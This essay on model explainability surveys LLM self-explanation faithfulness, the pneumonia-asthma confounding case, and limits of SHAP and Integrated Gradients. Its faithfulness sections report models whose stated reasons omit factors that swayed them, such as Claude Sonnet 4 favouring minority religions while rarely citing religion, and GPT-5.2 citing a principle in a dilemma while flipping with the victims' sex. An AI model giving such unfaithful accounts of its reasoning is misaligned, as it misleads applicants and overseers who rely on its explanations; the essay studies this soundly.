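The best evidence that models use such knowledge comes from an experiment much like the story of the two tables. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a few rows of scientific data and asked them to predict the missing value in another row. In one task, the data gave the depth and width of a beam and how far it bent under a load. Depth matters far more than width, but the two were equal in every example row, so the models couldn't learn this from the numbers. They then had to predict how far beams would bend when depth and width differed.

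The predictions followed the physics when the columns had the right names. When the researchers swapped the two names and left the numbers alone, the predictions tended to reverse, and with neutral names they did not lean in either direction. Across 25 tasks of this kind, swapping the names shifted the predictions in the expected direction in 92.1% of comparisons. A conventional classifier would have made the same predictions whatever the names were, because it does not take them as input.

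On 20 real datasets, correct column names helped most when examples were scarce. With five example rows, they raised the typical R² by 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed nearly all the benefit. With 100 rows, correct names added only 0.04. Knowledge from text can also mislead the models. In one soil-strength task, they predicted what the names suggested even when all five examples contradicted it. A bank with unusual customers might have the same problem.

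In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) tested three small language models on records from LendingClub, an American loan platform. The models saw the named details of each loan but no past outcomes. Given one loan that was repaid and one that wasn't, they would have ranked the repaid loan as safer 61% to 67% of the time, compared with 73% for a conventional model trained on more than 300,000 of the records. A classifier with no training records would have been guessing, so the language models must have used something they had learned elsewhere. That knowledge may have been shallow, because the feature with the largest attribution score in all three models was a letter grade for the loan's risk, and ranking an A above a G requires little knowledge of lending.

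### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

AlMarri and colleagues also asked the models whether each detail helps or hurts an application. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio hurts. Yet, judging by attribution scores, high ratios appeared to raise one model's estimates of repayment. This mismatch is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the question was about applications in general, and a model could answer it correctly without describing its own estimates. The attribution scores were also approximations from 250 loans.

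A more direct test is to change one fact in an application and see whether the decision changes and whether the written reasons mention that fact. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on seven language models from 2025, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another model suggested facts that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed only in the chosen fact. A fact counted as an unmentioned influence if changing it shifted approvals by more than chance would explain and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

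One of these facts was religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the first version and as outweighed by good credit in the second. Both explanations rely on factors that matter in lending, but neither explains why the decisions differed. Other unmentioned influences included gender in five of the seven models, always in favour of women, and good English in three.

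Some of the individual flips may have been due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that religion affected decisions overall than that it determined any particular one. The rewriting may also have changed more than the intended fact, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed facts to guard against this. The method can find only influences that a person or model proposes for testing. However, the models' written reasons did include many of the facts that affected their decisions. For a refused applicant who is legally entitled to the main reasons, the written reasons are therefore often informative but may leave out one that mattered.

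Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead how much the reasons reveal. If an explanation truthfully describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven datasets that ranged from heart disease and income to moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of which were also among those tested, acted as observers. Each saw a question and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

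(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without),

which is the net share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the score is 5/20, or 25%.

Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve.

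Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This seems right, but the advantage is small. In the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations scored 35.9% and those from unrelated models scored 31.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from what any capable model could work out about the answer, much as one loan officer can usually guess why another refused an application.

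### Training models to report on themselves

To rule out this kind of guesswork, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on the choices of 100 imaginary agents, each choosing between options of one kind, such as flats, loans or holidays. Each agent gave five attributes random weights, so it was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples showed the agents' choices but not their weights.

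The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights the models' choices revealed, compared with roughly zero for versions that hadn't learned these preferences. Further training on correct reports for half the agents raised the correlation to about 0.75 for the other half. The best figure for people describing their own choices is about 0.80. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, though common sense could have helped them more in guessing those. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models look inward. Learning to choose in a certain way may also teach a model to describe itself that way.

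A model can learn to detect what influences its answers and still leave it out of its explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might change the answer. Supervised training taught two small models to predict which insertions had changed their answers, with a correlation above 0.66, but their explanations still tended not to mention the words responsible.

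Reinforcement learning did better. The researchers rewarded a model for mentioning an inserted word if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and the improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to new kinds of influence. Training on random words had a weak effect on whether one of the models disclosed the influence of phrases that hinted at the user's opinion, and training on those phrases didn't help with random words. So a bank that trained its model to disclose the influence of income couldn't assume it would also disclose the influence of religion.

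Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about a model's internal workings as well as its choices. The questions included how the output would change if someone altered part of the internal calculation or removed part of the prompt. A copy retrained to explain the original model generally did better than a different model trained for the same job, even a more capable one. This isn't strictly self-explanation, because the retraining changes the copy. On one task, a closely related model did as well as the copy, so similarity may matter more than being the same model.

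### What would count as proof

All of these experiments measure faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the available measures rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary between tasks and models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models cannot access the processes that generate their outputs. This claim is hard to reconcile with the reports of random weights, unless the models learned the descriptions along with the preferences.

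Tests that only change the input cannot distinguish between models that make the same decision on every possible application. Suppose one model refuses heavily indebted applicants because it calculates what they would have left each month, and another because it has learned a rule that high debt is bad. If their decisions always match and both state that an applicant couldn't afford the repayments, these tests cannot show which model is telling the truth. Methods that examine the internal calculation, including those that translate activations into text, may be able to show this.

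Lipton was right about the bank's original table. The limit comes from supervised learning on such data, and no explanation can reveal knowledge of loans that the model never acquired. Broader training data removed that obstacle, and language models have been shown to use some of what they learn from text. Nobody has yet shown that a model's stated reasons for a particular refusal are reliably the true ones, or that they can't be, so for now this is a gap in current tools. A bank that mainly wants a model to handle news such as an employer's closure can already test this by adding the news to some applications and checking whether the estimates change sensibly.

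## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

The data in a pneumonia project from the 1990s had no column for treatment, so patients with asthma looked safer than their doctors believed they were. The bank's table had a similar gap, since it didn't record that an applicant's employer was about to close.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate program learned if-then rules that anyone could read, and one was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

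The rule described the records correctly. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

The team knew how to fix the networks' asthma error, for example by removing asthma as an input. They rejected the networks because nobody could read one to find out what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, a linear model that predicts probabilities. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but an expert could correct it by changing one number.

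*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the data, which cover 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The data include 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings. None of these is a treatment, so the explanation about intensive care must have come from people who knew how hospitals treated asthma. It is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures for it.

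### How the readable model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model to the same records. Logistic regression with one weight for age can only make the risk score rise or fall in a straight line as patients get older. An additive model gives each input its own curve, and training chooses the shape:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

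The log odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of death. A total score *s* corresponds to a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so a positive value raises a patient's risk above the baseline and a negative value lowers it.

A doctor can follow the whole calculation. For example, a baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. Being 86 adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 13.6% if everything else contributes zero. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the risk to at least 30%.

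The most accurate version also included ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which the researchers displayed as heat maps. They compared models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. The version with paired terms scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on this task.

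The asthma graph immediately showed the old pattern of lower risk. An expert could set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without retraining the rest of the model. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommend investigating before editing the terms. Another graph showed that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the database stored every normal rate as zero.

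Editing the asthma term is hard because the records don't contain the right value. Setting it to zero means that asthma makes no difference to risk, which would still be too optimistic if asthma patients do worse than others when treated at home. Any higher value is an expert's estimate. Deleting the asthma column and retraining may not help either, because the model could fit part of the same pattern through correlated inputs, such as wheezing.

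### Two uses for a predicted risk

The asthma term should stay as it is in a model used to forecast deaths under present care, because raising it would make the predictions worse. The company MediQual compiled the database mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. For that purpose, too, a model should match the death rate of similar patients who receive the usual treatment.

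A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to compare a patient's risk in hospital with the same patient's risk at home. This requires the effect of an action. Statisticians therefore distinguish between observing and intervening, and write the second with the word "do":

- P(death | asthma) is the death rate among the asthma patients in the records, under whatever care they received.
- P(death | asthma, do(home)) is the death rate if someone sent all such patients home, whatever their doctors would have chosen.

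The death rate among asthma patients who stayed at home would not show what the rate would be if all asthma patients stayed at home. Doctors tend to send home the patients who look well, so the death rate among those patients would be lower.

Each patient has one outcome under hospital care and another under home care, but only one of them happens. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) uses the usual name for this problem, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers instead estimate the average effect for a group of similar patients, which requires that some of them received hospital care and others home care.

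The pneumonia researchers knew that their data fell short of this. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, a paper on the rule-learning program, that the database contained only inpatients. Using it to choose patients for home care therefore assumes that people with a low death rate in hospital would do no worse at home. Their clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. One set of rules achieved this, labelling 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. But all of them had been in hospital, so the 1% was not an estimate of their risk at home.

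Prediction alone is sometimes enough for a decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that this depends on whether an institution already knows enough about the consequences of the alternatives. For example, if home care added the same small risk for every patient, a hospital could send home the patients with the lowest predicted risk. That assumption would be wrong if asthma patients depended on intensive care more than others did.

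### The same records from two worlds

In an invented example, a hospital treated 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, all in intensive care, and 50 of them (5%) died. It also treated 9,000 pneumonia patients without asthma, and 900 of them (10%) died.

In a hypothetical "hardy world", asthma patients have a 5% risk of death whatever their care, perhaps because they notice breathing trouble early. In a "rescue world", their risk is 20% without intensive care and 5% with it. Both worlds produce the same records of asthma and death. If the hospital withdrew intensive care from the next 1,000 asthma patients, about 50 would die in the hardy world and about 200 in the rescue world.

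No explanation of a model trained on these records can reveal what would happen without intensive care, by the same indistinguishability argument as with the two warehouses. This is another limit of supervised learning. Cooper and colleagues make a related point about causal diagrams, which use arrows to show what influences what. Several diagrams can fit the same records and predict deaths equally well but differ in the treatment effects they predict.

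Here too, the problem would remain even if the model were transparent. The model could be a single line, "5% with asthma, 10% without", and a reader who understood it completely still couldn't tell which situation produced those figures.

Transparency did help the pneumonia team, because it showed the pattern to people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that an algorithm alone usually can't supply an explanation and that someone has to add knowledge of the subject. But experts will mostly question patterns that look wrong. If intensive care lowered another group's risk from 20% to 10%, the same as everyone else's, the graph for that group would be nearly flat and nobody would have a reason to investigate it.

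### What would settle the question

Recording treatment would not help in the invented hospital, because every asthma patient went to intensive care and the new column would contain the same entry for all of them in both worlds. The hospital needs data on some asthma patients who received different care.

Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 had stayed on an ordinary ward, and that 5% of each group died. Intensive care could still have helped, if doctors kept the mildest cases on the ward and intensive care brought the sicker patients' risk down to the same level. To rule this out, an analyst has to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of care and the chance of survival. Doctors often act on things that nobody writes down, so people who know how they made these choices need to defend the assumption.

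With that assumption, researchers can build models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach, called prediction under intervention, in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. They would ideally train such models on randomized trial data, and they warn that the assumptions needed to train them on ordinary records may not hold, or may hold in one hospital but not another.

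A trial that assigned care at random would make the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. It would be unethical to send severely ill asthma patients home to see whether they died, so the trial would have to be limited to patients for whom doctors are unsure which care is better. Researchers could instead randomize access to the model, which Balcarcel and colleagues also discuss, by giving it to some hospitals or teams and not others and comparing their patients' outcomes. This tests whether using the model helps, although it may not reveal the effect of intensive care on any particular group.

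Cooper and colleagues wanted their predictions carefully validated, preferably in randomized trials. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* reports a partial check. It derives a rule from 14,199 inpatients, apparently the same ones Cooper and colleagues studied, and tests it on 38,039 more inpatients and on a group of 2,287 that included outpatients. Including outpatients was an improvement, but unless patients were randomly assigned to home or hospital care, the outpatients' survival doesn't show how the admitted patients would have fared at home.

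### True to the model or true to the data

Developers often explain less readable models with Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP charts that hospital staff found hard to read. The method starts from the model's average prediction and reveals a patient's features one at a time. It credits each feature with the resulting change in the prediction, then averages these credits over every possible order. At each step, it has to assume something about the features it hasn't revealed yet. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two usual assumptions.

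Observational Shapley values use the correlations in the data. If the method has revealed that a patient has asthma, it fills in the other features as they usually occur in asthma patients. Interventional Shapley values break those correlations and fill in the other features as they occur in patients generally. "Interventional" here refers to changing the model's inputs, not treating the patient.

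Suppose half of all patients have both asthma and a wheeze, and the other half have neither. A model subtracts one point for wheezing and ignores asthma. The average score is −0.5 and a patient with both features scores −1, which leaves a difference of −0.5 to explain. Interventional values assign all of it to wheezing. With observational values, whichever feature comes first gets the whole −0.5, because a patient who has one feature always has the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature −0.25, even though the model never uses asthma.

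Chen and colleagues call the interventional values "true to the model" and the observational values "true to the data", and argue that the choice between them depends on the purpose of the explanation. A borrower who was refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should attribute the refusal only to features that model uses. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about one fitted model, since many others might fit equally well.

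The test of the biologist's case used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. It first used a linear model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. For this model, observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. Training a different linear model that spread its weights across correlated genes worked about as well, and took seconds instead of six hours.

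*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two controversial. Chen and colleagues' answer seems right as far as it goes, but "true to the data" is easy to misread as "true to the causes". In the gene experiment, the researchers had made the response depend only on the variables in the table and random noise. In the pneumonia example, treatment was not in the table. Both kinds of Shapley value would attribute a reduction in risk to asthma, and that reduction would be the same in the hardy world and the rescue world.

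*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that uses a causal diagram. Its scores can depend on whether one feature causes another or a third factor causes both. The diagram makes the causal assumptions explicit, but the analyst still has to supply them. A diagram of the 46 pneumonia inputs would also leave out treatment, as the table does.

Caruana and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from their own graphs. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the fitting. Researchers can use the graphs to form these hypotheses, but they need further data to test them.

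### Accurate predictions that do harm

If a hospital in the rescue world acted on the asthma pattern, monitoring would eventually reveal the mistake, because the model would keep predicting a 5% death rate for asthma patients while 20% of them died. In other cases, acting on a harmful model makes it look more accurate.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves treatment for patients with the best prospects. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the people who would benefit most.

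Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC for predicting six-month survival is 0.60. Once the centre follows the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival halves, but the AUC rises to about 0.71. A manager who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

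A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. Balcarcel and colleagues describe one that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If doctors act on a warning and prevent the drop in pressure, the records will show a high predicted risk and no event, as if the model had raised a false alarm.

Checking whether predicted probabilities match observed rates doesn't solve this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature, in which a hospital starts using a model to choose treatment. They prove that if the probabilities match the observed rates both before and after the hospital starts using the model, then the model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

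Retraining can make the harm permanent. In an illustration by Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital reserves a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds the machine and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model estimates the chance at 0%. A faithful explanation of the new prediction could correctly name the transplant as the main factor, but a doctor could not learn from it that the hospital had stopped using the machine for these patients.

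*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. Both require the hospital to know which decisions the model affected. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates three steps that a record of the model's installation would not distinguish: whether the prediction entered the decision, how the clinician responded, and whether the patient received the intended treatment. Years later, an analyst may be able to reconstruct a prediction but not determine whether the clinician saw it, so the hospital has to record that at the time.

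## Using attribution scores to predict what a changed input would do

Anyone with access to a model can change an input and run it again, whereas nobody can observe the same pneumonia patient both at home and in intensive care. In practice, many people instead use attribution scores to infer how the model would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that with two of the best-known attribution methods, this inference can be no better than guessing.

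Suppose a hospital wants to buy a program that reads chest X-rays. Some of the training images carried the watermark of a clinic that treats serious cases, so the program may have learned to read the watermark as a sign of disease. An auditor has to decide whether the hospital can safely use the program. An explanation can support that decision only if it looks different for a program whose output would change if the watermark were removed than for one whose output would not.

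### How the two methods divide up a prediction

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both compare the model's output for a case with a baseline output, and divide the difference among the features.

SHAP scores are Shapley values, usually the interventional kind. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a group S keep their actual values and the rest take values from randomly chosen background records. With d features, the score for feature i is

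φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change in output, across these orders, when the method reveals feature i.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 for models with a well-defined slope, such as neural networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as the most widely used of the methods that follow a path through the possible inputs. The path is a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, to the actual input x:

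IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

The integral averages the model's slope with respect to feature i along the line. The method then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

For example, suppose a model multiplies two features, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 6, up from 0 at the baseline. If SHAP uses the baseline as its only background record, whichever feature it reveals last gets the whole 6. Each feature comes last in one of the two possible orders, so each gets an average score of 3. Integrated Gradients also gives each feature 3.

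Both methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the baseline. They are also linear, so if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. When a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Completeness and linearity make it natural to present the scores as shares of a prediction, but a feature's share is different from the effect of changing that feature. In the multiplication example, both features score 3, yet raising the first by 1 would add 3 to the output and raising the second by 1 would add only 2.

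### Opposite models with the same score

If a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score. It must equal the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline, whatever the model does elsewhere. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and there are two models:

U(t) = |t − ½| − ½

D(t) = ½ − |t − ½|

U falls from 0 to −½ at the midpoint, then climbs back to 0 at t = 1, where its slope is +1. D is its mirror image, with a slope of −1 at t = 1. SHAP subtracts 0 from 0 and gets 0 for both models. Integrated Gradients averages slopes of −1 over one half of the path and +1 over the other, and also gets 0 for both. But raising the feature to 1.2 makes U output 0.2 and D output −0.2.

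A third model that outputs 0 for every input also gets a score of 0. So a score of 0 doesn't show whether changing the feature would raise the model's output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Nonzero scores can mislead too. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example with the model x₁ − x₂² and a person whose second feature is 4. Raising that feature lowers the output, with a slope of −8. If the feature is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its average square is 13, so its Shapley value is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average square is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The model and the person are the same in both cases, but a reader who took the sign as advice on which way to change the feature would draw opposite conclusions.

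### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as running a test. The reader sees the scores for one case and says whether the model has some property, such as an output that rises when a particular feature rises. The test's sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the model has the property, and its specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it doesn't. Both figures are for the models on which the test does worst.

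The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a test always identifies 90% of the models with the property, we can therefore guarantee only that it correctly rejects 10% of the models without it. Ignoring the scores and answering "yes" at random 90% of the time would do equally well.

The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that differ near the input and can bend freely elsewhere, as U and D do. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. You can tell the direction of that slope from its scores whenever the feature differs from its baseline.

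It also assumes that the question concerns a region around the input that excludes at least part of the baseline. In the one-feature example, the auditor asks what happens just above or below 1, and the baseline is at 0. If the auditor had asked what would happen if the feature returned to 0, the score would give the exact answer, because it measures that difference. With many features, the score answers that question less precisely, because SHAP averages over cases in which other features have also changed.

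Under these assumptions, the proof constructs two models that have the same scores but behave differently near the input. It starts with one model that has the property and one that lacks it, and changes each of them far away from the input, where some of the baseline lies. This alters the model's baseline output, and so its scores, but not its behaviour near the input. Completeness and linearity determine how large the change for each feature must be for the scores to match. Because a test receives identical scores from the two models, it must answer "yes" with the same probability, p, for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

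This is another indistinguishability argument, and it establishes a limit of a method family. The limit covers every complete and linear method, including any not yet invented, but not methods that lack either property. Other proofs concern different demands. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about whether a ranking of features can survive retraining, and another proof concerns whether scores that guide people towards a better decision can also be robust to small changes in the input.

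### Trained networks and cancer trials

Models like U and D are artificial, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the ordinary way. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to infer whether changing a feature would move the output in a desired direction, and whether the network depended on a feature at all near the example (the auditor's question about the watermark). On both tasks, the methods were often close to random guessing.

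They also question a prominent medical use of Shapley values. Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, used the records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer to imitate completed drug trials under different entry rules. Each imitation gave a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients and is below 1 if the treatment helps. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that the Shapley value of an entry rule is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that rule, over all combinations of the other rules. Liu and colleagues considered relaxing the rules that appeared to have little effect.

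A rule with a small average effect can still have a larger effect when it is dropped from the full trial. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trial has an age limit and a blood-test requirement. The hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither rule, 0.70 with either one alone, and 0.80 with both. Adding the age limit lowers the ratio by 0.10 when there is no blood-test requirement and raises it by 0.10 when there is one, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is zero. But dropping the age limit from the full trial would lower the ratio from 0.80 to 0.70.

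The theorem does not strictly cover this use, because it requires each input to take more than a few values and an entry rule is either on or off, but the arithmetic of the example doesn't depend on the theorem. Liu and colleagues' main result is also safer than an argument from Shapley values alone, because they recalculated the hazard ratio after relaxing the rules. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, the number of eligible patients doubled and the ratio fell by 0.05. The criticism applies mainly to claims about individual rules that nobody checked this way.

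### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for models in general. Once someone has defined the question precisely, they can answer it by changing the input and looking at the output. Running U and D at 1.2 is enough to tell them apart. An auditor who wants to know whether a watermark affects the diagnosis for one X-ray can run the program on that X-ray with and without the watermark. Doing this for 1,000 X-rays takes 2,000 runs and shows how often the diagnosis changes and by how much.

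*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the input has a clear effect. It trains a classifier to distinguish cars from cats after adding a small white square to the corner of every car image. The classifier is right on 98% of test images with the square and 63% without it. The accuracy of a classifier trained without the square hardly changes.

Broader questions take more runs. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether any combination of small changes to ten features would alter the output. Trying five values of each feature would take 5¹⁰ runs, nearly ten million. Random sampling takes fewer if the auditor can tolerate a small chance of error. If 1% of the allowed changes alter the output, 459 random tries have just over a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

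SHAP also has to run the model repeatedly, so it doesn't necessarily take less computation than testing changed inputs directly. An exact calculation for ten features covers 1,024 groups of features, and with 100 background records it needs about 100,000 runs. Practical versions of SHAP take shortcuts to reduce that number, but an auditor who tests inputs directly can also reduce the number of runs by asking a narrower question.

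Sometimes a single gradient, the model's slope at the actual input, is enough. Gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The gradients of U and D at 1 are +1 and −1, which is the information their scores lacked. A gradient is reliable for changes small enough that the slope stays roughly the same. If the slope is 1 and can change by at most 2 for each unit the feature moves, raising the feature by 0.2 must raise the output by at least 0.16. If the feature increases by more than half a unit, the slope could turn negative along the way.

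This guarantee requires a limit on how fast the slope can change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that limiting only the slope is not enough. A function can have a gentle slope everywhere and still wiggle, and a gradient taken on one side of a tiny wiggle gives no information about the overall trend.

### Whether ordinary models behave better

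The theorem is about the worst case, and models aren't trained to make explanation methods fail. A real network may be smooth or simple enough for its SHAP scores to be a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments count against this as a general defence of SHAP, since their networks were not built to fail. Later work gives a better idea of which kinds of structure make the scores a better guide.

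Günther and colleagues ask what a person can rule out after seeing an explanation. The person starts with a class of functions that the model might belong to, and discards those whose prediction differs from the model's on the case being explained. An explanation is informative if it then restricts what the remaining functions could predict on some sample of other cases. The researchers call this weak requirement necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

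SHAP fails even this requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores for a case depend only on the average output and on points that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can make any predictions on a finite sample of other cases, using regions so small that they contain none of those points. The proof extends to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't remove the problem. A tree of limited depth can have only so many regions, so the scores become informative if the person knows that the depth is limited.

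A similar result holds for additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. For these models, SHAP correctly gives the height of each feature's curve at the patient's value. But if the curve could be arbitrarily jagged, a doctor could infer nothing about its height at age 71 from its height at 70. The doctor can instead read the height at 71 from the graph of the curve.

The defence is partly right, since structure can make scores informative, but the reader has to know that the structure is there. Lenders and hospitals that give someone a list of scores rarely guarantee anything about the model's complexity. Günther and colleagues also set a strict standard, because they count a function as ruled out only if the explanation excludes it with certainty. They leave open whether a reader could draw conclusions that are very probable but not certain, and they accept that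 explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

Even a very simple model can have misleading scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is. If the first is 0, the output is −½ when the second is 0 and 1½ when it is 1. For the input where both features are 1, SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of ¼, assuming all four combinations are equally common. But changing the second feature would leave the output at 1, while changing the first would raise it to 1½. The model is a decision tree only two levels deep, so Günther and colleagues' theorem makes its SHAP scores informative, but someone who read them in the usual way to change the output would change the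 wrong feature.

Limiting how fast the output can change doesn't help either, as the title of *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) suggests. Neither U nor D ever has a slope steeper than 1, yet their scores are identical. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the averages inside SHAP with a logical test based on whether fixing a group of features guarantees the prediction. In their example, fixing the first feature guarantees it and fixing the second doesn't, so the test identifies the feature that matters. However, it doesn't show in which direction the output would move.

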